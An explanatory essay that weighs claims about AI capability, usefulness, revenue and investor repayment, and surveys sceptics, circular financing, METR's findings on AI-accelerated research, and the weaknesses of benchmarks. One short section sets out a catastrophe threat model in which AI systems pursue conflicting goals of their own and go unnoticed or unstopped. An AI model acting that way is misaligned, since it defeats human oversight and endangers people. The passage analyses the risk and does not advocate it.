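# Evaluating claims about AI progress and the commercial returns to AI development

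## Four separate claims about AI progress and profit

Artificial intelligence (AI) models are computer programs that learn patterns from very large collections of text, images and code, and use those patterns to answer questions, write software or carry out longer tasks. A handful of companies build the most capable ones, known as frontier models. Training and running these models takes computing power ("compute"), which requires specialised chips, buildings to house them and a lot of electricity. The pace of investment in AI has no historical precedent, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), and the companies investing expect to earn the money back.

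Plenty of people doubt that they will. Others doubt that the models are as good as their makers say, and the two doubts get tangled together. A model solves a hard problem, and someone concludes that AI shares are cheap. A developer reports a huge loss, and someone else concludes that the technology doesn't work. Neither conclusion follows, because at least four claims lie between a clever model and a satisfied investor:

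- *Capability:* models are getting better at the tasks people give them.
- *Usefulness:* that ability gets real work done, even after subtracting the time people spend setting it up and checking the results.
- *Revenue:* customers pay for the work.
- *Repayment:* the payments will cover what investors put in, plus a return for the wait and the risk.

The claim about capability has the best support of the four, and the other three are harder to settle. The Bank of England wrote in July 2026 that AI progress had been faster than many experts expected. The Bank has no AI product to promote, and it follows AI because a crash in AI shares could hurt the British financial system.

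### Where the claims come apart

A capable model can exist for years before it changes how much anyone produces. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes the date when an ability first exists, the date when it reaches widely used products, and the date when it measurably affects productivity or jobs. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

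The same authors warn against assuming that AI will be as slow as electricity, since software spreads through the internet almost at once, and the chatbot ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. This is a fair point about distribution but a weaker one about usefulness, because sign-ups only measure adoption, and the lag in the factories came between adopting electricity and becoming more productive.

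Cost can also limit the use of a capable model. Long jobs with many steps of reasoning use more compute, which the Bank of England notes could make some of them too expensive for widespread use. Firms also take time to trust a new tool with important work.

People can disagree about whether AI is useful because they mean different things by "useful". In *Decoding the AI Bubble*, the business-school professors Benartzi and Puntoni compare two studies and point out that the studies addressed different questions. In a survey of about 800 executives, roughly 75% reported that AI had already improved productivity, decisions or routine tasks, while in a study from MIT only 5% of firms could show an effect on profit. A firm can save its lawyers an hour a day without increasing its profit if they spend the hour on something that brings in no money. Neither study is very strong evidence, since executives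 may flatter their own projects and the MIT study rests on 52 interviews and a survey of 153 senior leaders.

A seller may earn very little even from work that is plainly valuable. Suppose a model can review a contract for $5 of compute, and the customer would happily pay $1,000. A lone supplier could charge close to $1,000. If five suppliers offer equally good models, each has a reason to undercut the others, so the price falls towards $5 and the customer keeps nearly all the benefit. Further progress doesn't help the sellers if they all make it at about the same time, because when the cost falls to $2, the price falls too. The models in this example are capable and useful, and they bring in revenue, but there is almost no profit to repay anybody.

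Something like this seems to have been normal in the past. *Who Gains from Innovation?*, from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators in the postwar economy captured about 2.2% of the total benefit their innovations created. They kept about 7% at first, and that share then shrank. Nordhaus compared this with the internet-era stock boom. If the "new economy" firms of the late 1990s could have kept 90% of the benefit from a burst of productivity growth, their value would have risen by $6 trillion, close to what the stock market added between 1995 and 2000. At 2.2%, the same burst would justify roughly a fortieth of that increase.

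An average over the whole economy isn't enough to determine how much of AI's benefit its makers will capture, because a few firms might keep rivals out for a long time. Even a small share of an enormous benefit would be a lot of money. But anyone who argues that AI will be worth trillions to its makers because it will be worth trillions to the world needs to state an extra premise about competition.

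AI can also bring in revenue without being useful. In June 2026, Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* described how Amazon employees ran throwaway tasks to climb an internal leaderboard that ranked staff by AI use, until the company shut it down. If Amazon had been buying that AI from another company, the seller would have seen growing demand.

Money that arrives later is also worth less today, because an investor who waits for it could have earned a return elsewhere. Benartzi and Puntoni consider a company that will produce $100 of value in five years. If the discount rate, the yearly return the investor demands, is 10%, the company is worth about $62 now. If the same $100 arrives in year ten instead, the company is worth about $39. In their more pessimistic case, with $50 arriving in ten years and a discount rate of 20%, it is worth $8.

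Their historical example is Pets.com, which sold pet food online at a loss and went into liquidation in 2000. The idea was sound, and by 2025, 55% of pet food sales were online, but the company's shareholders did not benefit from that growth. Amazon survived the same crash, but its share price fell by 94% and took nearly ten years to recover.

The repayment claim requires more than the other three together, because profits must be large enough and arrive on schedule. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, concluded in *Financing the AI boom* (2026) that whether the boom can last depends on AI firms meeting high earnings expectations. Even a firm that grows very fast can miss those expectations.

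### The separate question of catastrophe

People often make a fifth claim alongside these four, which is that AI will cause a catastrophe within years, such as mass death or a permanent loss of human control. In one common version, AI systems will pursue goals of their own over long periods, those goals will conflict with what people want, and people will fail to notice or stop them. In another, people will use AI to build a weapon or attack a power grid, and the defences will fail.

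None of the four claims supplies those premises. They concern how well models perform, what that performance is worth and who gets paid, not what goals a system might have, who would be watching it or whether a safeguard would work. Sarma and colleagues write that a system might do well across many kinds of intellectual work and still lack "the autonomous goal-pursuit that raises safety concerns". An investor could accept all four claims, buy AI shares and still think the catastrophe claim baseless without contradicting herself.

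Someone can also, without contradiction, expect the whole industry to go bankrupt and fear what it builds in the meantime. Sarma and colleagues note that models well short of general human ability might pose serious risks in hacking, biology or persuasion, and that a dangerous ability can matter before it is widely used. A model could therefore be dangerous even if its developer never released it or earned any money from it.

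The claims aren't fully independent. A person who thinks that models can do nothing difficult will struggle to explain how they could do anything catastrophic. Funding also links the claims, since investors who hope for returns pay for the compute used to build better models. If investors lose that hope, progress may slow, and a catastrophe that depends on more capable systems would be further off. That would weaken the claim that a catastrophe will happen soon, but it wouldn't affect the premises about goals and safeguards.

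Those premises are also hard to settle by argument. Sarma and colleagues report that in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, people with excellent records on short-range forecasts still disagreed substantially with subject experts after debating AI risk with them for months. A laboratory's quarterly loss would have had little relevance to either side's case.

### Who builds what, and who pays whom

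The answer to "Will the investment be repaid?" also depends on whose investment is meant, because several kinds of company are investing and one kind can succeed while another fails. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) divides the industry into five layers, from bottom to top: chips, data centres and cloud services, data and the tools for handling it, models, and the applications that people use.

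Nvidia, an American company, is the best-known supplier of chips. It relies on specialists such as TSMC in Taiwan, which manufactures chips; SK Hynix in South Korea, which makes memory; and ASML in the Netherlands, which builds the machines that print the circuits.

The data centres belong mostly to hyperscalers, companies that build and rent out computing facilities on the largest scale. Epoch AI, a research group, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* shows that about three quarters of Google's compute comes from chips Google designed. The other four companies rely mainly on Nvidia.

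Companies that train frontier models are called labs. Google DeepMind is part of Google, whose advertising profits can fund it. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such parent, and Bernstein and Cummings (2026) stress in *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* that they must keep raising outside money to cover their losses. Both labs own little of the hardware they use, though this may be changing. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists both as reportedly interested in owning compute, with Anthropic planning to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026.

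In the simplest case, a law firm pays a lab for access to a model, the lab pays a hyperscaler for compute, the hyperscaler pays Nvidia for chips, and Nvidia pays TSMC to make them. But the labs spend more than their customers pay them, and investors make up the difference. The hyperscalers also need outside money. According to the Bank of England, AI companies' investment needs outgrew the cash from their own businesses in 2025, and they increasingly turned to borrowing. A good part of the money that reaches the chip makers therefore comes from shareholders and lenders who hope that paying users will come later.

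Some AI developers buy computing power from their own shareholders. *Circular Financing Doesn't End with Nvidia* (Baker, 2026) describes how Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic in 2023 and 2024 and another $5 billion in 2026, while Anthropic was buying compute from Amazon. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is also both an investor in Anthropic and a supplier to it. When Anthropic spends a dollar of Amazon's investment on Amazon's data centres, Amazon has both the shares and a dollar of sales, though no outside customer has paid for anything yet. Baker, a critic of the boom, accepts that there is nothing wrong with investing in a promising customer. But this arrangement makes a hyperscaler's AI sales a poor guide to what users will pay.

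It also ties the companies' fortunes together, though not evenly. Nvidia gets its money when it sells a chip, but the hyperscaler that bought the chip has to earn the price back over the chip's working life, which nobody can predict with much confidence. Bernstein and Cummings observe that if cheaper rivals took the labs' customers, the hyperscalers would lose some of the demand for their compute and some of the value of their stakes in the labs.

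Sarma and colleagues give AI firms' spending a little weight as evidence that it will be profitable, because the firms know the business and are risking their own money. But the biggest spenders are often the firms making the boldest predictions, so the spending and the predictions are hardly independent evidence. A firm may also spend heavily because it fears being second, however likely it thinks a profit is.

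### How the debate moved

Axios divides the three years to mid-2026 into phases of suspicion, mania and reckoning. At first the doubts were about the technology. Companies had committed historic sums before anyone had proved that AI could reliably automate work, and a crash looked inevitable. Agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, then made those doubts look dated, and firms rushed to put AI everywhere. One such agent was Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. In the reckoning that followed, Uber used up its annual Claude Code budget in four months and capped employees' use. The consultancy Bain found that savings at 951 large companies were well below projections, though most of the companies planned to spend more. According to Axios, the newest sceptics are customers who think the models work but wonder whether they are worth the price. Axios concedes that these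 customers are early adopters and that most of the economy has barely started using AI.

There are three broad competing views. The rapid-transformation view is that AI will automate AI research and then change the world within about a decade. The gradual-adoption view is that AI will matter in the way electricity or the internet did, with effects that spread over decades. The overinvestment view is that AI is useful but will not earn enough, soon enough, to repay what companies are spending on it. The overinvestment view fits easily with gradual adoption, because slow adoption delays revenue. It is also compatible with rapid transformation if, because of competition, the gains go to everyone except those who paid for the data centres.

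## How sceptics argue without expecting catastrophe

Well-known defenders of the gradual-adoption and overinvestment views make different arguments. Two computer scientists think society will absorb AI slowly, and two economists think the profits will arrive too late. A technology writer thinks much of the demand is circular, and a cognitive scientist thinks the models aren't dependable enough. Any one of these arguments could be right even if the others are wrong, and none depends on AI being worthless or deadly.

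### Narayanan and Kapoor: AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). The word "normal" is no insult, since they apply it to electricity and the internet too. To the gradual-adoption view they add that people can and should keep control of AI as a tool. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI changes the economy when people use it, not when a lab develops it.
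2. Between a capable model and changed work come slower steps. Someone has to build a product, users have to learn it, and organisations have to rearrange themselves around it, which takes decades.
3. Many of the obstacles lie outside the model, so a better model doesn't remove them.
4. Therefore AI will take decades to transform the economy, even if models improve very quickly.

In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan explained why factories took so long to reorganise around electricity. Owners first tried to replace steam with electric power and change nothing else, which didn't work. The gains came only when they redesigned the whole factory, with power wherever they wanted it. His example of an obstacle outside the model is the clinical trial, which can need thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have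 a Speed Limit?*, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra describes another obstacle. Makers of self-driving cars can't fix failures until the cars encounter them on real roads, and the public may not want to be the test subjects.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor criticised readers who had come round to their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them. They expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities advance quickly, so a weak model doesn't support their thesis and a breakthrough doesn't undermine it. This position is consistent, but it means that only evidence about how people use AI can test the thesis.

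Sceptics think software provides some evidence of bottlenecks, because few regulations stand in the way there and programmers took up AI early. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) cite a study of 100,000 developers in which coding agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases. They attribute the difference to the work before and after coding, which includes deciding what to build, testing it and taking responsibility for it. The figures do suggest a bottleneck, but 30% more releases is still a big effect for such new tools.

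The best-known reply comes from the team behind AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years and soon far surpasses human ability. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) argues that Narayanan and Kapoor study the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. Hospitals may be slow to buy a tool that predicts sepsis, but the reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer a survey by the American Medical Association, in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys presumably counted different things as use, and neither side can prove much with figures that depend so heavily on the question asked.

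The main disagreement, though, is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the research that produces better AI systems. AI 2027 expects it within two to ten years. It argues that the usual barriers wouldn't slow adoption in AI labs, because labs are expert users and face little regulation. The resulting superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could then work on the obstacles outside the labs too, for instance by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that improving an AI's design can't overcome obstacles that have nothing to do with its design. Yet in a footnote to their guide they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and more likely so if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. Narayanan similarly says in his keynote that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some such discontinuity.

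The most direct public evidence on whether that condition is near is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates frontier models, spent 11 weeks on the question. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimate of the pace ranges from 1.1 times, which would be almost no acceleration, to 2.9 times, depending on the benchmark analysis. It falls to 1.4 times when other labs' models are included.

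*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts this several months ahead of the AI 2027 timeline. Anthropic is more guarded. Its statement *When AI builds itself* describes recursive self-improvement as AI that designs its own successor with full autonomy, and says the company has not reached that point.

In a September 2026 note, Narayanan cautioned against conflating four things: handing tasks to AI, automating a whole process, faster progress, and self-improvement or an intelligence explosion. He expects people to keep the jobs that nobody can specify well enough to hand over. METR's estimate two months later is evidence that delegation had produced faster progress at one lab, but not that full automation, self-improvement or an intelligence explosion will follow. Narayanan thinks human control could break if the loop closes fully, and he wants regulators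 to concentrate on that point.

Another of his claims has become hard to defend. In the July keynote he said that language models seemed nowhere close to the "Eureka moments" of great science. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Narayanan's underlying argument, that AI does best at tasks whose results someone can verify, has held up better, since a computer can check every line of this proof.

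The events of 2026 therefore weakened the idea that self-improvement is remote, along with some of the confidence based on it. They weakened the claim about clinical trials, courts and the habits of large organisations much less.

### The trouble with the word "normal"

Much of the dispute over "AI as Normal Technology" is about its title. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI agents to do most of the cognitive work in software engineering while people supervise, much as an operator controls a crane, and they think the pattern will reach most knowledge work. Few people would call such a change normal. They have admitted in their guide that "AI as Technology" would be a better title in an ideal world, but they wanted to make clear their opposition to talk of superintelligence. A legal scholar reviewing the essay for Jotwell, a journal of scholarly reviews, expects the label to produce "constructive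 misinterpretation".

Critics of AI also dislike the word. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk in a series on AI in education, Watters (2026) recalls that the same two authors had written the bestseller *AI Snake Oil* only a year earlier.

*ai is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also raises a logical objection. It grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this puts AI in the same class as past technologies. That seems right, because the early part of an explosive curve is also gradual. *AI 2027* describes its own model as having a very steep slope but no sudden jumps.

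*Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay's assumptions, finds that the thesis rests on a forecast that nobody will quickly build an AI clever and versatile enough to escape the pattern of earlier technologies, and on people choosing to stay in charge and keep up their other safety measures. That second assumption makes the thesis hard to score, because a choice can't turn out true or false as a forecast can. If companies hand over control and the world changes quickly, Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably say that everyone ignored their advice. The two sides differ less in practice than their titles suggest. The AI 2027 team calls the pair "maybe 75% allies", and the two teams later wrote a joint essay about their common ground.

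### Bernstein and Cummings: the profits will come too late

The economists Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, and Ryan Cummings have no quarrel with the technology. Bernstein and Cummings call it a powerful new tool, and Cummings expects trillions of dollars of profit for somebody. Their objection is about dates:

1. To justify what they're spending, firms need about five or six times their present AI revenue by 2030.
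2. Customers may eventually pay that much, but not so soon.
3. Profits that arrive late won't repay the investment, because waiting is itself a cost.
4. Therefore AI is a financial bubble, however useful it turns out to be.

Bernstein and Cummings argue that the AI labs are losing money much faster than Amazon and Uber did, two companies that optimists cite because they prospered after years of losses. In 2025 Anthropic lost about $1.76 for each dollar of revenue and OpenAI about $1.60, more than double Uber's rate in 2016 and more than five times Amazon's in 1999. Customers also have alternatives, and large firms such as AT&T are switching more of their work to open-source models, which are free for now.

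The best answer is that revenue has been growing very fast. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024, 4.7 in 2025 and an annualised 8 in early 2026. Revenue that doubles every year reaches five and a half times its starting size in about two and a half years, so growth could drop from eightfold to twofold and revenue would still reach that level before 2030.

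But that calculation is more favourable to the industry than it looks, because Todd counts the AI developers' revenue, whereas Bernstein and Cummings start from what the hyperscalers must earn. Each new data centre also raises the amount required. And the acceleration in Todd's figures comes mostly from Anthropic's rising share of the total. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so total growth would speed up even if neither company's did. Todd himself asks whether Anthropic can keep up its pace once it makes up most of the market.

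The Riemann proof hardly affects this argument, which doesn't depend on doubting the models. Revenue growth does affect it, because it makes the schedule look less hopeless, though we can't tell from a few years of growth whether buyers will keep increasing their spending at anything like this rate. Bernstein and Cummings have already called AI a bubble more than once. Their more precise claim, about revenue in 2030, can't be checked yet.

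### Zitron: much of the demand is circular

Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter about the technology industry, is angrier than the economists and thinks much less of the product. Zitron (2026), in *The Rot-Bomb Bubble*, published on 1 December, makes a case that one can separate from the anger:

1. The hyperscalers' AI revenue depends heavily on two customers, OpenAI and Anthropic.
2. Both customers lose money, so they pay partly with investors' cash, some of which came from the hyperscalers.
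3. The hyperscalers have signed enormous contracts of their own on the assumption that the payments will continue.
4. Therefore AI sales overstate what outside customers want to buy, and if either lab can't pay, the hyperscalers will still owe the money.

About $24.1 billion of Microsoft's roughly $34 billion in AI revenue in the 2026 fiscal year came from OpenAI. Zitron also cites a Federal Reserve report that nine AI and technology companies have over $3 trillion in off-balance-sheet commitments. He calls all nine hyperscalers, though they include Nvidia, Broadcom, Anthropic and OpenAI. He adds what the two labs have promised to pay and arrives at a total of more than $4.6 trillion.

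That total probably counts some of the same computing capacity twice. If OpenAI owes Oracle for the use of a data centre, and Oracle owes a landlord for the building, the total includes both debts, even though OpenAI's payments are supposed to cover Oracle's rent. Zitron's worry still applies after correcting for this, because Oracle would owe the rent whether or not OpenAI paid.

One reply is that OpenAI and Anthropic have customers too, and those customers are spending more, even if subsidised prices account for some of the increase. Zitron denies that AI revenue growth is accelerating dramatically, but Todd's figures for the period up to early 2026 are evidence against this, as are some of Zitron's own. He puts OpenAI's payments to Microsoft in the latest quarter at about $10 billion. Four quarters at that rate would total $40 billion, two thirds more than in the previous fiscal year,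 though this growth is in the kind of revenue he distrusts.

Zitron's record as a forecaster of decline is poor. He published *Have We Reached Peak AI?* in March 2024, but on Todd's figures the leading companies' revenue more than tripled that year and more than quadrupled the next. Zitron (2026), in *AI Is Slowing Down*, forecast decline again in June. By December he was reporting in his own newsletter that Microsoft had spent a little over $45 billion on long-lived assets in one quarter, compared with about $115 billion in the whole previous fiscal year, which doesn't fit a slowdown. He also claimed in the June essay that the industry needs at least $3 trillion in revenue by the end of 2030, and it's too early to judge that claim.

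His sums are also worth checking. In June he calculated that 190 gigawatts of planned data centres, at $80 billion to $100 billion per gigawatt, would cost $9.5 trillion to $15 trillion. The correct total is $15.2 trillion to $19 trillion. The mistake weakens his own case, so it doesn't suggest bad faith. Developers may never build many of those data centres anyway.

His account of who pays whom has held up. Nothing in the second half of 2026 made Microsoft's AI sales less dependent on OpenAI, and his figures suggest that the amounts at stake grew.

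### Marcus: half the time isn't good enough

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus aims at the evidence for capability itself. METR's best-known measure of progress is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. Marcus objects that a success rate of one half says little about dependable work:

1. People have taken the rapid growth of this measure as a sign that AI will soon do long jobs unaided.
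2. Most employers need a worker who succeeds nearly every time, or who at least knows when something has gone wrong.
3. A model can improve at the first without improving much at the second.
4. Therefore the growth in task length doesn't show that AI is close to replacing the people who do those tasks.

Some of the best support comes from Narayanan's research group. Narayanan points out that an agent that scores 70% might complete the same 70% of tasks every time, in which case a firm could safely give it those tasks. Or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any task, which would make it close to useless for unsupervised work. The agent benchmarks his group examined didn't distinguish between these cases. So the group measured whether agents were consistent, coped with small changes in their surroundings, could tell if they had succeeded, and failed in ways that were recoverable. Over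 about two years of models from three frontier companies, accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

Marcus's opponents can answer that an unreliable worker is still valuable when its work is easy to check. If a program can recognise a correct answer, a model may fail many times without much harm, and the user keeps the attempt that passes. Mathematics is the extreme case. Nobody needs to know how often Claude went wrong while working on the Riemann hypothesis, because a computer checked the final proof.

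Much paid work isn't like that. Even in programming, where automatic tests are common, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a dataset in which developers kept only 44% of the code that agents produced. The developers had volunteered for the study, so they may not be typical. A lawyer's advice or a doctor's treatment plan has no automatic checker, and for such work the objection is as strong as it was in January.

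Marcus's longer record is similarly mixed. The title of his 2022 essay about the method behind today's models, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, now looks plainly wrong. But he also argued there that the method works best where rough results are good enough and mistakes do little harm. A lot of successful AI use still fits that description or happens where a machine can catch the mistakes.

### Who gains from exaggeration

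Many sceptics, and plenty of people who haven't followed the details, suspect that nobody who talks up AI can be trusted. Companies want their products to look powerful, especially before they sell shares. People who warn of catastrophe also need those products to look powerful, or nobody would listen. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) presents several points that could support this suspicion about METR's report. Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the most useful evidence, METR has close ties to the industry, and Anthropic was about to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion.

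These are good reasons to discount what Anthropic says about itself. They aren't reasons to believe the opposite. The usual way to weigh a statement is to compare how likely the speaker would be to make it if it were true and if it were false:

odds after hearing it = odds before × (chance of hearing it if true ÷ chance of hearing it if false)

If a salesman would praise a car whatever its condition, his praise has a likelihood ratio of one. It doesn't change the odds that the car is good, so the buyer still has to inspect it.

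If the suspicion is right, a company's claims about its models should go further than what outsiders find, but Anthropic's claims were more cautious than outside assessments. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In its share-offering documents, Anthropic wrote only that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, though not on this report, thinks the company has already met it. A company might well prefer to understate its models' capabilities, since admitting that one has crossed a danger threshold invites regulators' attention.

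One company's caution doesn't clear the whole industry of suspicion, and evaluators have their own stake in the importance of what they evaluate. The redactions are a more serious problem than anyone's motives, because METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't redo the analysis. Anthropic's motives don't matter for the Riemann proof, which came from the company the same month, because anyone with the software can check it.

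It's also a mistake to treat the companies and the people who warn about them as one group. Mowshowitz writes that self-improvement on this schedule would probably kill everyone, and that society could stop the labs. He would be unlikely to write this if he were trying to help Anthropic sell shares.

Sceptics have audiences and incomes too. Zitron opens his essays with an advertisement for a newsletter that costs $70 a year. Narayanan and Kapoor are turning their essay into a book, and Marcus has sold several books. An author whose readers pay for scepticism could lose readers and income by changing his mind. After a television appearance, Zitron's critics complained that he had no money in the market and therefore no "skin in the game", which he took as a compliment to his morals. They would presumably also have objected if he had bet against Nvidia. Neither objection would help establish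 how much of Microsoft's AI revenue comes from OpenAI.

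## Benchmark scores and capability indices as evidence

If outsiders could measure a company's models, they would not need to guess at its motives. They usually try to measure models with benchmarks. The review *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) describes a benchmark as a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers have typically adopted as a shared way to compare models. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and forecasters fit trend lines to them.

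It's tempting to treat a score as a property of the model, but it also depends on choices that the testers made. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, breaks a score down roughly like this:

score = h(ability; set-up, budget, judge) + error

Here h stands for one version of one test. Nobody knows the value of h, so the formula is only a way to keep track of the terms, but it shows how a score can rise while the model's ability stays the same.

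### How a score comes about

Someone first writes or collects the benchmark's tasks. A tester then chooses a prompt, the text that presents each task to the model. For longer tasks, the tester also supplies a scaffold, software that lets the model open files, run code and try again. The tester sets limits, such as the number of attempts or the amount of text the model may produce. Finally, the results are marked against an answer key or by a program, a person or another AI model.

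Mistakes in a benchmark's questions limit how high a model can score. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from history to genetics, was once the standard test of language models. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model can't get much above 93% without cheating, as Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Since 2024, every frontier model has scored between 88% and 93%, where a difference of a point or two may be noise. The test is saturated, meaning its scores no longer separate the best models.

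Scores on much harder tests also rise to the maximum. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, solved 32% of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The best score is now 100%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page.

Models also learn from text on the internet, where benchmark questions often appear along with their answers. A model that has seen an answer in training can repeat it without being able to work it out, a problem known as contamination. Developers can also inflate a score without contamination by training heavily on the kinds of questions a popular benchmark uses. Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively than others.

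Benchmark scores depend on how the test is set up. Epoch AI found that its results sometimes differed from those of other testers for the same model and test, and attributed this to differences in settings. It couldn't identify the exact cause because testers often don't report their prompt or their "temperature", which controls the randomness of a model's answers. Costa also cites research in which a fixed budget made some systems look weaker than they were or changed their ranking.

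The grading rule can change a benchmark score even if everyone agrees about each answer. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 33.2% on GDP.pdf, a test of professional questions about long documents. The test has 1,275 marking criteria for 100 documents, and a task counts only if the answer meets all of that task's criteria. If each document has one task with about 13 criteria, and the model misses criteria at random, a model that scores 33% under this rule would have met about 92% of the criteria.

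A test with clean tasks and a fair grader can still lack construct validity, meaning that it measures something other than what people care about. Lee points out that most benchmarks use self-contained, easily verified tasks, whereas at work it often isn't clear what needs doing, and colleagues may disagree about whether someone did it well.

### The rise and retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, ran into nearly all of these problems within 18 months. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented it as a more reliable, human-checked subset of an older test. Each of its 500 tasks is based on a real problem report from one of 12 public Python projects. The model receives the project's code and writes a patch. The grader then runs unit tests, small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should.

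AI companies competed on SWE-bench Verified until February 2026, when OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended that they stop. The top score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, a gain of 30 tasks. OpenAI audited 138 tasks, 27.6% of the benchmark, and found flaws in at least 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks), often because the tests rejected correct solutions. The known flaws were therefore large enough to obscure the six months of progress. If no model could legitimately pass any of the 82 flawed tasks, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. Epoch AI lists a best score of 83%.

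Many solutions had also leaked. The Decoder, a news site, reports OpenAI's finding that leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. Leaked answers raise scores and faulty tests lower them, and nobody knows which effect was larger for a given model. The site also suggests that OpenAI may have a strategic motive, since a contaminated test can make its rivals look better. Even if it does, the tasks are public, so a rival that thinks the audit is unfair can repeat it.

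Brand and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, call the benchmark one of the best public tests of coding agents but note that it concentrates on simple bug fixes in familiar projects. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the 12 projects whether they would accept patches that had passed the automatic tests, and they would have rejected many. The study was small, covering only 95 of the 500 problems, but a real patch needs these maintainers' approval.

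OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, with longer and more realistic tasks. According to OpenAI, scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, after which the company examined that benchmark for faults too. The 57-point rise could come from better programming, leaks or both, and the score alone can't show which.

### Many benchmarks on one scale

Since benchmarks wear out so fast, no single one covers many years of progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many of them into one scale. They worked at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind paid for the research. Their model is

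score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the capability of model m and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps every score between 0 and 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%, and the slope α_b sets how sharply scores rise around that point. Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be placed on the same scale if other models' scores link their benchmarks.

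Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the index, but with slopes of 0.08 and 0.21:

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The same improvement in capability raises the score by 20 percentage points on one test and 47 on the other. This is a good reason to distrust any claim about the speed of progress that relies on one benchmark.

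The capability index uses arbitrary units, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, set at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Epoch AI calculates that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. At that rate, it rises by the difference between those two models about every 17 months. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this feature had improved by only 6 points a year.

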